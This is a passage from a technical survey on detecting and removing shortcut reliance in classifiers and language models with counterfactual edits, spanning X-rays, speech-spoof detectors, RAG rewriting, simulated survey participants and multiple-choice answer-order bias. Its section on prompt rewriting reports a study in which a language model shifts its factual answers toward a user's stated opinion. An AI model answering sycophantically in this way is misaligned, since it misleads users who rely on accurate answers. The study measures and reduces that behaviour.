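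Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in image classifiers in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out random patches of photographs, the predictions of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Predictions flipped quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, and with a quarter of the image gone, the predictions were largely unrelated to its content. In such a model, a flipped prediction after masking is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on what was masked.

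Using a vision transformer avoided most of this bias, because it processes an image as a set of patches and can skip some of them. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out also reduced the bias, but the test then applies to the retrained model instead of the original.

Missingness bias is dangerous because it can look like a consistent preference. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumour". After they masked irrelevant regions, the classifier labelled it "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking:

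bias = Σ q(c) log(q(c) / p(c)),

where p(c) is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share of masked inputs. If a model labels 50% of clean scans and 90% of masked scans "healthy", with the rest labelled "tumour", the bias is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5), or about 0.37. A value of 0 means that the class shares did not change.

Sridhar and colleagues also propose a repair that leaves the model frozen. They fit a linear correction to its outputs so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the clean one. In their tests on medical data, this often reduced the bias more than retraining did. However, masking a feature the model relies on should change its prediction, and a correction fitted to undo such changes could hide that reliance. It would be safer to fit the correction on masks that leave the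 suspected shortcut visible.

Edits to text can also change too much. In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one language model rewrites retrieved passages and a smaller one answers a question from the result. They asked whether rewriting helps mainly because the rewritten text contains the answer. The usual test replaces the answer in that text with a standard mask token and checks whether the smaller model still does better than it would with the raw passages.

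On the dataset 2WikiMultihopQA, the reader scored 4.1 points higher with one placeholder than with the raw passages on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. With four other placeholders, including the word "thing" and a string of symbols, it scored 3.3 to 7.8 points lower than with the raw passages. The apparent additional benefit of rewriting therefore came from the choice of placeholder. On a second dataset, HotpotQA, all five placeholders gave a negative result, so one placeholder may be enough in some cases, but a tester can't know this without trying others.

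Li and colleagues therefore compared replacing the answer with a mask token to a placebo, which replaced a random span of equal length with the same token. Removing the answer lowered F1 by 28 to 64 points more than the placebo did, across 12 combinations of models, datasets and rewriting arrangements. Both versions contain the mask token, so the comparison cancels any general effect of the token, but not an effect that depends on where it appears.

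### Edits that make the model infer something else

Even an edit that changes exactly the intended words can change what the model assumes about the person in the text. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in experiments where language models play human participants. Suppose a model plays a 30-year-old man talking to one of two health coaches. The model may continue the conversation as a serious athlete would if the coach uses technical language, and as someone less active if the coach is less technical. A difference in satisfaction between the two conversations could then come from the change of person as well as the change of coach.

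In a real experiment, random assignment makes the participants in both conditions alike on average. Let L be the attributes in the prompt, X the full set of a person's attributes, and A the condition. The experimenter wants to average the outcome over P(X | L), which is the same for both conditions. A language model simulating the experiment was trained on data in which different kinds of people end up in different conditions, so it effectively averages over P(X | A, L), which can change with A. Lin and colleagues conclude that such a simulation resembles an observational study, even though it looks like an experiment.

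To detect the problem, they use negative controls, which are questions about traits of the simulated person that the condition could not have changed, such as race, citizenship or political party. They compare the answers under the two conditions using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the answer probabilities. If the answers are 60% "Democrat" and 40% "Republican" under one condition and the reverse under the other, the distance is 0.2.

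Most of the experiments used 100 simulated people with 30 trials each. In an opinion survey, where the two conditions were leading statements in favour of different answers, the distances between conditions were substantial across models. When the simulated people instead discussed films with a biased assistant, two of the smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, showed very little difference. Small distances are hard to interpret without a baseline, because some distance is expected by chance. For an evenly split yes-or-no trait, 30 answers under each condition would give an average distance of about 0.1 even if nothing had changed.

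Adding details to the prompt often reduced the distance, but the choice of details mattered. In the survey, adding general demographics such as region and income at first increased the distance for several models, and adding questions about the specific topic then lowered it. In the conversation experiments, the distance hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, also found that adding detail can make simulated people give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions.

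The consequences for a shortcut test are milder. If changing "he" to "she" in a biography leads a classifier to treat the person as more junior, and so to predict "paralegal", the pronoun still caused the change, so the classifier does rely on it and the flip rate is correct. But the tester cannot conclude that the model responds to gender directly. Stating the person's seniority in both versions would help separate the two explanations.

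### Checking an editor

Different checks catch different faults, so testers will usually need several of them.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read a sample of edits beside the originals | Misunderstood instructions, or a target feature that did not change | Small but frequent changes in style |
| Count typos, words, names and numbers after edits in each direction | Off-target changes, including those that depend on direction | Anything that nobody thought to count |
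| Compare the scores of originals and double rewrites | Off-target changes that affect the score | Whether those changes depend on direction |
| Vary the correlation between the target and a suspected off-target feature | Errors that the second rewrite does not cancel | Features that the editor always adds in one direction |
| Use several placeholders and a placebo of equal size | Responses to an unnatural input | Effects that all the placeholders share |
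| Ask the model about traits that the edit should not affect | Inferred attributes | Traits that nobody asked about |
| Run the whole procedure on data with a known effect | The total error of the estimate | Faults that occur only in real data |

Reber and colleagues found two problems by reading the edits. When the original text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, until they changed the instructions. Other texts had no clear sentiment to reverse, such as a neutral question about folding clothes, which described the clothes as "frustratingly square" after two rewrites.

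The editor in the worked example repairs typos only when rewriting towards positive, so its error depends on which originals contain typos, and varying a correlation in the dataset would expose it. Varying a correlation would not expose an editor that adds exclamation marks to every positive rewrite and removes them from every negative one, because the double-rewrite estimate would be wrong by the same amount on every version of the dataset and would therefore look stable. Counting exclamation marks in the rewrites in each direction would reveal the problem.

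Testers can also prevent some off-target changes by restricting which parts of the text the editor may rewrite. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes an editor that rewrites only the phrase expressing an opinion, for example turning "lasts all day" into "drains quickly", and copies the rest of the review unchanged, including any typos. This works for opinions confined to a phrase, but not for a feature such as formality that runs through the whole text.

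Automated filters can discard bad edits. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) rewrites answers to measure how length and formatting affect the grades they receive from panels of language models, and keeps only the pairs that pass programmatic checks. The paper also shows that the upper bound on the error of its normalised estimate is proportional to the editing and sampling errors divided by the size of the effect, so an editor good enough to detect a strong bias may be too inaccurate to detect a weak one.

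The last check in the table requires data with a known effect, which is hard to get because even edits by people only approximate a true counterfactual. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) build such data by specifying a causal graph of concepts, such as a job applicant's race and experience, and having a language model write a text from the concepts' values. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, update any concepts that depend on it, and generate the text again with all random choices fixed. The reference effect therefore includes these downstream changes, which a test of one isolated feature would try to exclude.

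They used these data to compare several ways of estimating a concept's effect on five models. Matching, which compares a text with similar existing texts that have a different value of the concept, performed best overall, ahead of generating counterfactual edits. The benchmark's texts are synthetic, so this ranking may not hold for real ones. Still, where similar unedited texts exist, matching provides a useful second estimate that does not depend on an editor.

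## Edits to images, sound and scientific data

A tester can turn a man's biography into a woman's by swapping a few words. Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray is harder, because the editor has to invent the ribs and tissue that the pacemaker hides. With sound recordings and protein sequences, it is often unclear which part of the input carries the shortcut and which carries the evidence.

### Removing a pacemaker with a diffusion model

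Pacemakers are a common treatment for heart disease, so a classifier may learn to diagnose heart disease from the pacemaker. At a 2024 computer vision conference, Weng, Pegios and colleagues, in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, presented an editor that can remove a pacemaker from an X-ray or add one. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and works as follows:

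1. Add noise to the original X-ray, but not so much that the anatomy disappears.
2. Remove the noise in small steps. At each step, a classifier that recognises pacemakers pushes the image towards "no pacemaker", while a penalty keeps it close to the original.
3. From halfway through, find the region where the new image differs most from the original, and restore the original everywhere else.

The region in step 3 is a spatial mask that the method computes automatically. An older method, DiME, ran a complete denoising process within every step to give the classifier a clean image. The new method uses a quick estimate of the clean image instead, which cut the time to edit 1,000 face photographs from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

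To check the edits, the researchers trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart from three sets of X-rays. In the three sets, respectively, 100%, 75% and 50% of the diseased patients had pacemakers, as did 0%, 25% and 50% of the healthy ones. AUROC in the table is the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Diseased patients with a pacemaker | AUROC, same correlation | AUROC, balanced test set | Mean absolute change after edit | Fall in disease score after removal | Rise in disease score after insertion |
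|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

All three measures of change rise with the correlation, as they should. But the mean absolute change is 0.12 even for the classifier trained on balanced data, although adding or removing a pacemaker has almost no average effect on its output. Much of that 0.12 is probably a response to small off-target changes. The absolute measure therefore barely separates the 75% classifier from the balanced one, while the effect of removing a pacemaker separates them clearly.

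The same experiment with chest drains, a common treatment for a collapsed lung, shows why it is worth testing both removal and addition. For the classifier trained with a perfect correlation, removing a drain lowered the disease score by only 0.04 on average, but adding one raised it by 0.22.

The main weakness is that the editor can learn spurious correlations too. If most patients with pacemakers in its training data have enlarged hearts, editing an image towards "no pacemaker" may also shrink the heart, and the test would count the effect of the smaller heart as an effect of the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the pacemaker classifier only on diseased patients. The mask also helps, but only with shortcuts that occupy a small part of the image.

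### Changing the view of a chest X-ray

The view of a chest X-ray affects the whole image, so masking part of the image can't remove its effect. Patients who can stand usually have a posteroanterior (PA) X-ray, in which the beam enters through the back. Patients who are too ill to stand more often have an anteroposterior (AP) X-ray, in which it enters through the front. A classifier might therefore use the view as a clue to disease.

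*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, September 2026) introduced RadCF, a generative model that redraws an X-ray as it might have looked from the other view. RadCF treats each image as the product of four recorded attributes (view, sex, age, and whether the patient has an effusion, which is fluid around the lungs) and random noise, which stands for everything else about the patient. To edit an image, the researchers run the model backwards with the true attributes to recover the noise. They then change the view, keep the noise and the other attributes, and run the model forwards.

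Hospitals rarely have enough data to train such a model from scratch, so the researchers trained it on one large dataset, CheXpert, and adapted it to another, NIH-14. With 5% of the NIH-14 data, the adapted model successfully changed the view in 99.3% of images, compared with 68.4% for a model trained from scratch on the same 5%.

RadCF was less successful at keeping the disease unchanged. In one test, according to a separate classifier, only 72.6% of images kept their effusion status after a change of view, compared with 80.7% after a change of sex and 82.7% after a change of age. Since all three figures are low, some of the mismatches will be the classifier's mistakes. But the figure for view is the lowest, so some of those edits probably added or removed signs of an effusion, and a diagnosis that changes for that reason is not evidence of a shortcut.

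To see whether the edits could still expose reliance, the researchers trained effusion classifiers on ten versions of the NIH-14 data in which view and effusion were increasingly correlated. In the most biased version, 81% of PA images showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of AP images. Editing the view of the test images changed 11% of predictions for the least biased classifier and 47% for the most biased. AUROC on unedited images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten, so an engineer with only one of these classifiers would have had little reason to suspect that it relied on the view.

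As a control, the researchers flipped the images, shifted them slightly and varied their colours, and the share of changed predictions did not rise with the bias. This control does not use RadCF, so it cannot show whether the classifiers respond to RadCF's artefacts. Sending an image through RadCF without changing any attribute would be a better control. Still, RadCF edited the images for all ten classifiers, so its artefacts alone would not easily explain a rise from 11% to 47%.

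To reduce the reliance, the researchers also added edited X-rays to the training data and retrained the classifier (counterfactual data augmentation). They compared this with repeating images from the rare combinations of view and effusion, and with ordinary augmentation such as cropping and rotation. The three augmented training sets were the same size. The table shows the results under the strongest bias. The last column is the difference in AUROC between AP and PA images.

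| Training data | Predictions changed by view edit | AUROC, real images | AUROC, edited images | Gap between views, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.593 | 0.703 | 0.531 | 0.084 |
| Rare combinations repeated | 0.468 | 0.734 | 0.581 | 0.030 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 0.655 | 0.714 | 0.528 | 0.036 |
| View-edited images added | 0.115 | 0.712 | 0.683 | 0.071 |

(The untreated figure of 0.593 comes from a separate run from the 47% above. It varied a lot between the five parts of the data used for cross-validation, with a standard deviation of 0.197.)

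The fall from 0.593 to 0.115 is large, but almost all the evidence for an improvement comes from edited images. On real images, AUROC hardly changed, and repeating the rare combinations did better on both AUROC and the gap between views. A classifier retrained on RadCF's edits might also have learned to ignore the particular way RadCF changes a view. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers guarded against this by using one version of RadCF to make the training images and another to run the test. But the main text lists the same version for both, so it is not entirely clear how independent the test was.

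### The causal assumptions behind the X-ray edits

RadCF's edits depend on a causal graph in which the recorded attributes produce the image. Xing and colleagues assume causal sufficiency, meaning that the graph includes every confounder. They expect real data to violate this assumption and note that it can't be tested from images and labels alone.

Suppose that very ill patients tend to have both AP X-rays and tubes in their chests. If the attributes don't include severity or tubes, RadCF may learn to draw tubes whenever it changes a PA image into an AP one. A classifier that responds to the tubes would then seem to respond to the view.

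The method also assumes the noise is independent of the attributes. The researchers tested this by training a probe to predict the original view from the recovered noise. For an adapted version of RadCF, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.967, where independence would give 0.5. The noise therefore carries a lot of information about the original view, although the edit is supposed to change the view and keep only what is specific to the patient.

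The researchers argue that the images can be useful even if the assumptions fail. The experiment with ten levels of bias supports this, since it shows that the edits can rank classifiers by their reliance on the view. However, the experiment does not establish that a change rate of, say, 20% means the view alone would alter 20% of real diagnoses.

### Deleting parts of an image

Another approach is to delete parts of the input without replacing them. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) do this for vision transformers, which convert each patch of an image into a token. For each of the 196 tokens, they delete only that token, rerun the model and record how far its confidence in the correct class falls. Deleting tokens instead of blacking out patches avoids most missingness bias.

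The researchers then compare the tokens inside a box around the labelled object with those outside it. Their preferred score is

M-TSI = (largest influence outside the box) / (largest influence inside the box).

If the most influential outside token lowers confidence by 0.12 when deleted and the most influential inside token lowers it by 0.08, the score is 1.5. Scores above 1 are interpreted as a sign of a spurious correlation. A second score, A-TSI, uses the average influences instead of the largest, so a single watermark has less effect on it.

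Kang and colleagues tested three models with the same architecture on photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes. One model was trained on labels, and the other two were trained with DINO and MAE, which are methods of pretraining without labels. On the 26,317 photographs that all three models classified correctly, the mean M-TSI was 0.64 for the model trained on labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. On photographs that at least one model got wrong, the means were higher, at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84 respectively. The researchers looked at several hundred high-scoring photographs and found cases where the models used watermarks, or used people to recognise sports equipment.

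But a high score does not always indicate a shortcut. Among correctly classified photographs, the label-trained model's highest class mean was 4.99, for "space bar". The influential tokens outside the box presumably showed the rest of the keyboard, which many people would consider a reasonable clue. The score also tends to be higher for small objects. A ping-pong ball may fill a single patch, so the score compares the largest of 195 influences outside the box with one inside it.

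Deleting one token at a time can also miss a watermark that covers several patches, if any one of them is enough for the model's prediction. The researchers acknowledge that they have not validated the scores against known shortcuts. The method is therefore most useful for finding suspicious features, which a tester can then remove completely or insert into other images.

### Adding silence to speech

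Detectors of synthetic speech often do very well on standard benchmarks and badly on recordings from elsewhere. One suspected cause is the amount of silence in the recordings, which in some benchmarks differs between real and fake ones because of how people produced and processed the files.

*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) divides the features of a recording into three groups. Intrinsic artefacts, such as the distortions that a speech synthesiser leaves in the voice, are the legitimate evidence. Idiosyncratic artefacts, such as the length of the opening silence, depend on how someone prepared the files and are possible shortcuts. Channel effects, such as phone-line compression, are unrelated to whether the speech is real.

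Silence contains little or no trace of the synthesiser, so adding it doesn't change the evidence in the voice. If the detector then does worse, it was probably relying on the silence. Changes to the spectrum are harder to interpret. For example, cutting the frequencies below 2 kHz may remove a shortcut, but it also removes much of the voice, including distortions that a good detector should use. When the researchers applied this cut to both real and fake recordings, all the detectors in the study did much worse, even those trained to resist shortcuts. The researchers take this as a sign that the cut hides legitimate evidence.

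To test the effect of silence, the researchers added four seconds of it to the start of the fake recordings in ASVspoof 2019, a standard benchmark. All the detectors combined XLS-R-300M, a pretrained speech network, with a classifier. Some were trained with RawBoost, which adds artificial noise and distortion to the training data. For others, the researchers also trimmed silence at random, simulated phone compression and made several other changes. Performance is measured by a detection cost that combines missed fakes and rejected real recordings, so lower is better. The last column is calculated from the other two.

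| Training | Cost before | Relative change | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawBoost, speech network left unchanged | 0.109 | +1.43 | 0.26 |
| RawBoost | 0.004 | +63.73 | 0.26 |
| RawBoost, with data from a second benchmark | 0.006 | +15.60 | 0.10 |
| Trimming and other changes | 0.203 | +0.49 | 0.30 |
| Trimming and other changes, with data from a second benchmark | 0.261 | −0.22 | 0.20 |

The edit raised the RawBoost detector's cost by about 0.25 and that of the detector trained with trimming by about 0.10. Rubio and colleagues emphasise the relative changes (63.73 against 0.49), which make the RawBoost detector look more than 100 times as sensitive to silence. But its cost before the edit was only 0.004, so almost any increase would be huge in relative terms, and even after the edit it had the lower cost. The researchers also conclude that detectors trained with trimming no longer depend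 on silence at all. That is too strong, because the increase of 0.10 was about as large as the increase for the RawBoost detector with extra data.

A rise of 0.25 is still good evidence of a shortcut. The real recordings and the decision threshold stayed the same, so the whole increase must come from fakes that the detector now classified as real.

The length of the silence may explain the detector's failure. The detectors process about four seconds of audio, and the paper does not state whether the researchers added the silence before or after shortening the recordings. If they added it before, the detector would have received almost no speech. Adding silence to the end of the fakes should avoid this problem, because a detector that keeps the first four seconds would still receive the original speech. That edit still raised the RawBoost detector's relative cost by 43.73, or about 0.17 in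 absolute terms, so the shortcut probably does not depend on the order of processing.

The researchers use phone compression as a comparison, reasoning that a channel effect should harm all detectors about equally. With GSM compression, the relative cost rose by 0.81 for the RawBoost detector and 0.68 for the one trained with trimming. They contrast this with the 100-fold difference for silence, but the compression results come from ASVspoof 2021, where the costs before any edit were much higher. On that benchmark, silence at the start of the fakes raised the relative costs by 0.57 and 0.29, so the RawBoost detector is still more sensitive to silence, but only by a factor of two.

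### Inputs that combine an image and text

Counterfactual Modality Attribution is meant to show which input determined a model's answer when the model receives both an image and a text. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) introduced the method, which uses diffusion models to search for small edits to both inputs that together change the model's prediction. It then runs the model on every combination of original and edited inputs.

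Suppose a model predicts "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) from an X-ray and a doctor's report, with these log-odds:

| | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 3 | 2 |
| Edited image | −1.5 | −2 |

When both inputs are edited, restoring only the image raises the log-odds by 2 − (−2) = 4, and restoring only the text raises them by −1.5 − (−2) = 0.5. Restoring both raises them by 5, and the interaction is the 0.5 by which this exceeds the sum of the separate effects. The image accounts for 80% of the total, and the text and the interaction for 10% each.

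An X-ray should matter for this diagnosis, so a large contribution from the image isn't a fault in itself. The method therefore compares the three contributions with those for a reference set of inputs. It measures how far each input is from its neighbours in that set and gives it a rank α, roughly the share of reference inputs at least as unusual. A person then reviews each input whose α is at or below a threshold α₀, along with the edits that changed the prediction. With α₀ = 0.05, the method flags inputs that would be among about the most unusual 5% of the reference set.

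The researchers tested the method on classifiers with planted shortcuts. In images of handwritten digits, a 3 × 3 marker in the corner indicated the digit 0 in 2% of inputs. In another version, a line of text revealed the answer in 2% of inputs. In OpenI, a dataset of chest X-rays with reports, a hospital marker indicated an abnormal X-ray in 6% of 2,182 studies. The AUROC for detecting reliance on the shortcut was 0.987 for the digits and 1.000 for the X-rays.

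These figures don't depend on a threshold. They mean that inputs with the shortcut almost always ranked as more unusual than inputs without it. In practice, however, someone has to choose the threshold α₀ without knowing which inputs are affected. If 20 of 1,000 inputs contained a shortcut, and the threshold flagged all 20 along with 5% of the other 980, the reviewer would receive 69 inputs, of which 29% would contain the shortcut. Hasić and colleagues also warn that the usual guarantee on the false alarm rate does not apply, because they use the same reference inputs to define what is typical and to calibrate the ranks.

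A more basic limitation is that the method looks for unusual reliance, so it may miss a shortcut that most of the model's answers depend on. It would be a poor test for the attorney and paralegal classifier, in which gender can influence every prediction. The search may also favour some edits over others, because the model's scores guide the choice of text edits more directly than the choice of image edits.

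### Comparing relevant and irrelevant edits in drug discovery

Models that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein should depend on the parts of the molecules that interact. *ISAAC* (Tarantino, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this in frozen models by making two sets of edits to each input. Mechanistic edits change components that prior knowledge identifies as relevant. Spurious edits, which serve as controls, change the same number of components in the same way, but choose them at random from elsewhere in the input.

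For each input, the researchers take the median change in the model's output after the mechanistic edits, m₁, and after the spurious edits, m₂. The Reasoning Score is

RS = |m₁| / (|m₁| + |m₂|).

Suppose the mechanistic edits change the output by −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6, and the spurious edits change it by −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The medians are −0.7 and −0.2, and the score is about 0.78. A model that responds equally to both kinds of edit gets a score of 0.5. The model's overall score is the average over all inputs.

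On Davis, a standard dataset of drugs that inhibit proteins called kinases, models with similar accuracy had substantially and reproducibly different scores, so the score can help someone choose between them.

The score is harder to interpret for a single model. A mechanistic median of 0.009 and a spurious median of 0.001 give a score of 0.9, although the model hardly responds to either set of edits. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel. If the mechanistic edits change the output by −2, 0.1 and 2, their median is only 0.1, and a spurious median of 0.2 gives a score of 0.33. Tarantino and colleagues intend this cancelling because they want to measure consistent effects, but a low score therefore does not show that the model ignores the relevant components. Reporting the two medians alongside the score would help.

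Spurious edits in this method change random components outside the relevant region rather than a suspected shortcut, so they may rarely change a particular feature that the model relies on. If the prior knowledge is incomplete, some of the "spurious" components may matter for binding.

### Planted and naturally acquired shortcuts

Researchers plant shortcuts so that they know what a test should find. Hasić and colleagues added artificial features, such as the corner marker. Weng and colleagues and Xing and colleagues used real pacemakers and real views, and made only the correlation artificial by choosing which X-rays to train on. Their approach is more realistic because a real pacemaker varies between patients and overlaps with the anatomy, while a corner marker always looks the same. They also varied the strength of the correlation and found that the measured reliance rose with it, which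 is much better evidence that a test works than success on a single extreme case.

These experiments do not show how often the same tests would find a shortcut that nobody planted. The researchers knew which feature to look for, and their clearest results come from very strong correlations. When the share of diseased patients with a pacemaker fell from 100% to 75%, the effect of removing the pacemaker fell from 0.40 to 0.14. A natural correlation may be even weaker.

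Natural shortcuts also tend to occur with other features. Xing and colleagues suggest that, in practice, patients with a severe effusion are more likely to have an AP X-ray because they are less mobile. In their biased training sets, effusions were associated with PA X-rays instead, which separates the view from the signs of severe illness that would often accompany it in a hospital. There, it would be harder to tell whether the classifier uses the view or those signs.

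The silence in the speech recordings is a natural shortcut, and showing that detectors rely on it takes several kinds of evidence. Rubio and colleagues showed that silence distinguished real from fake recordings in the training data, and that adding silence made the detectors accept more fakes and moved their internal representations of real and fake speech closer together. They had no otherwise identical detector that was known to ignore silence. The detectors trained with trimming come closest, but their training also differed in several other ways.

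A tester who has the training data can partly close this gap by varying the strength of the natural correlation. For example, they could train one detector on recordings selected so that silence is equally common in real and fake speech, and others on increasingly unbalanced selections. If the test gives similar results for all of these detectors, a negative result for the original detector is little evidence that it doesn't rely on silence.

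## Removing a shortcut by averaging predictions over edited inputs

The edits that reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut can also remove much of that reliance without changing the model. To classify a biography, someone can produce one version about a man and one about a woman, run the model on both, and average the two predictions. The gender in the original then doesn't affect the result, because either gender leads to the same two versions. Matton and colleagues call this counterfactual test-time augmentation (CTTA). Their October 2026 theory concerns how much weight each version should get. Researchers had already used simpler forms of the idea for particular shortcuts.

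### Averaging over answer orders

Language models often favour an answer to a multiple-choice question because of its letter or position. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved all the correct answers in MMLU, a standard exam benchmark, to the same position. The open model llama-30B got 68.2% of the questions right when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. For gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy ranged from 60.9% to 74.2% depending on the position, and asking the model to consider the options without bias did not reduce its preference for certain letters.

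The order of the answer options is an easy shortcut to edit, because a program can change it without changing anything else. The usual correction runs the model on several orders and averages the probability it gives each answer, whatever the answer's position. Four options have 24 possible orders, so people often use only the four rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC), which put every answer in every position once. Averaging over all 24 orders gives the same result whatever order the options started in. Using only rotations doesn't quite guarantee this, because starting from DCBA gives four different orders, so the average can still depend on which options are next to each other.

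*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) takes a majority vote over a model's answers under ten random orders of the options. On five benchmarks, this raised InstructGPT's accuracy by 1 to 8 percentage points and GPT-4's by 0 to 2. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) applies the same idea to language models that judge two competing responses. The judge scores each response in both positions, and the response's final score is the average.

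Zheng and colleagues also proposed PriDe, a correction that needs less computation. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to two factors: the model's general bias toward that letter, and the probability it would give the answer next to it without that bias. PriDe estimates the bias by reordering the options of a few questions, for example 5% of them, and divides it out of the predictions for the rest, so most questions need only one run.

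A common objection to all these corrections is that they leave the model unchanged. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. They instead use reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing the same answer across different orders of the answer options. They report less bias than with several corrections applied at test time, including PriDe. Unlike averaging over all 24 orders, however, this training encourages consistent answers but does not guarantee them.

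### Rewriting the prompt without the shortcut

Another option is to remove the shortcut and use a single prediction. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, did this for sycophancy. They asked the open model LLaMA-2-70B-chat factual questions that included a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." The model rewrote the prompt without the opinion, then answered the rewritten prompt.

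Showing the model only the rewritten prompt, without the user's opinion, raised accuracy on 200 prompts from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% it reached when the user gave no opinion. Asking the model for an unbiased answer gave 71.7%, and with that instruction it was right only 38% of the time when the user had suggested a wrong answer. Showing it both the original and the rewritten prompt gave 74.5%, so it matters that the model never sees the opinion.

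The rewriting also removes useful hints. When the user suggested the correct answer, the untreated model did better than when the user gave no opinion, and the rewriting removed that advantage. Whether this counts as a loss depends on whether the model should consider the user's view. Weston and Sukhbaatar also note that the rewriting sometimes fails to remove irrelevant text, and that weaker models may make mistakes copying long passages.

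### Inserting random values

*Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2024) introduces out-of-context prompting, a method for any shortcut that a user can name. The model rewrites the text to hide the shortcut, rewrites it again to include a randomly chosen value of the shortcut, and then makes its prediction. It usually repeats this three times and takes a majority vote.

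This method aims at a weaker guarantee than counterfactual invariance, which applies to every single text. The weaker guarantee, stratified invariance, applies to groups of similar cases:

P(Ŷ(z) = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ(z′) = y | S = s),

where Ŷ(z) is the prediction when the shortcut has value z, and S is the variable that defines the groups. (Elsewhere in this section, s is a value of the shortcut.) If S is the occupation, making all the attorneys in the data women must leave the share that the model labels "attorney" unchanged, although the answer may change for some individuals. Finer groups bring the guarantee closer to counterfactual invariance.

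Cotta and Maddison tested three models, gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-4-turbo and LLAMA-3-70B, on nine combinations of task and attribute. They measured bias as the largest difference between attribute values in the rate of positive predictions within a group. Out-of-context prompting produced less bias than an ordinary prompt in 23 of the 27 cases. The best alternatives, which included telling the model to be unbiased, produced less bias than the ordinary prompt in 13 or 14 cases. Out-of-context prompting lowered F1, a measure of classification performance, by at most 0.05 on average and 0.10 in the worst case. Each estimate of bias used only 200 examples, so the count of 23 is better evidence than any single comparison.

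Random values add noise because, with two genders and three draws, all three versions have the same gender a quarter of the time, and the vote then reflects only what the model predicts for that gender. The rewriting instructions also include the value of S, which for most of these tasks was the model's guess at the label. If that guess depends on gender, the rewritten text may retain some of that dependence. Cotta and Maddison acknowledge that the guarantee then holds only for groups defined by the guess.

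### The general form

CTTA makes one edit for every value of the shortcut, so it doesn't need random draws. Let x(s) be the version of text x in which the shortcut has value s, and let M(x(s)) be the frozen model's probability for the positive class, here "attorney". The CTTA prediction is

f(x) = Σ w(s, x) M(x(s)),

where the weights w(s, x) are at least 0 and add up to 1. Equal weights on all values correspond to averaging over answer orders. Putting all the weight on a neutral value corresponds to rewriting the prompt without the opinion.

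The prediction is invariant to the shortcut if the weights depend only on the relevant content of the text. A biography and its gender-swapped counterpart describe the same work, so they lead to the same edited versions, model outputs and weights. This assumes that the editor changes only the shortcut. The argument fails if the weights depend on the gender in the original, for example if the original always gets 90% of the weight.

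Many sets of weights satisfy this condition, so invariance alone does not determine which to use. Matton and colleagues define the ideal predictor, f*, as the invariant predictor with the lowest error. It gives the probability of the label given only the relevant content. They prove that CTTA equals f* if the weight on each value is

w*(s, x) = P(shortcut = s | relevant content of x),

with the probability taken over the training data. Among people in the training data with a particular description of their work, some share are men and the rest are women. Weighting the two predictions by these shares gives the overall probability that someone with that description is an attorney, by the law of total probability.

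### How the shortcut shifts a prediction

Under the causal graph that Matton and colleagues assume, the shortcut adds a constant to the log-odds:

logit M(x(s)) = logit f*(x) + λ(s),

λ(s) = log [P(s | positive) / P(s | negative)].

Here, logit means log-odds. The result follows from Bayes' rule. In the graph, the shortcut and the relevant content are independent given the label, so each multiplies the odds by a separate factor and therefore adds a separate term to the log-odds. The derivation also assumes that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly.

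In the earlier example of 100 attorneys and 100 paralegals with a 95% correlation, λ is log(0.95 / 0.05), or about +2.94, for a man and about −2.94 for a woman. If a biography's work description gives an ideal probability of 0.60 for "attorney", the odds are 1.5.

- The man's version has odds of 1.5 × 19 = 28.5, a probability of 0.966.
- The woman's version has odds of 1.5 / 19 ≈ 0.079, a probability of 0.073.
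- Equal weights give (0.966 + 0.073) / 2 ≈ 0.52.
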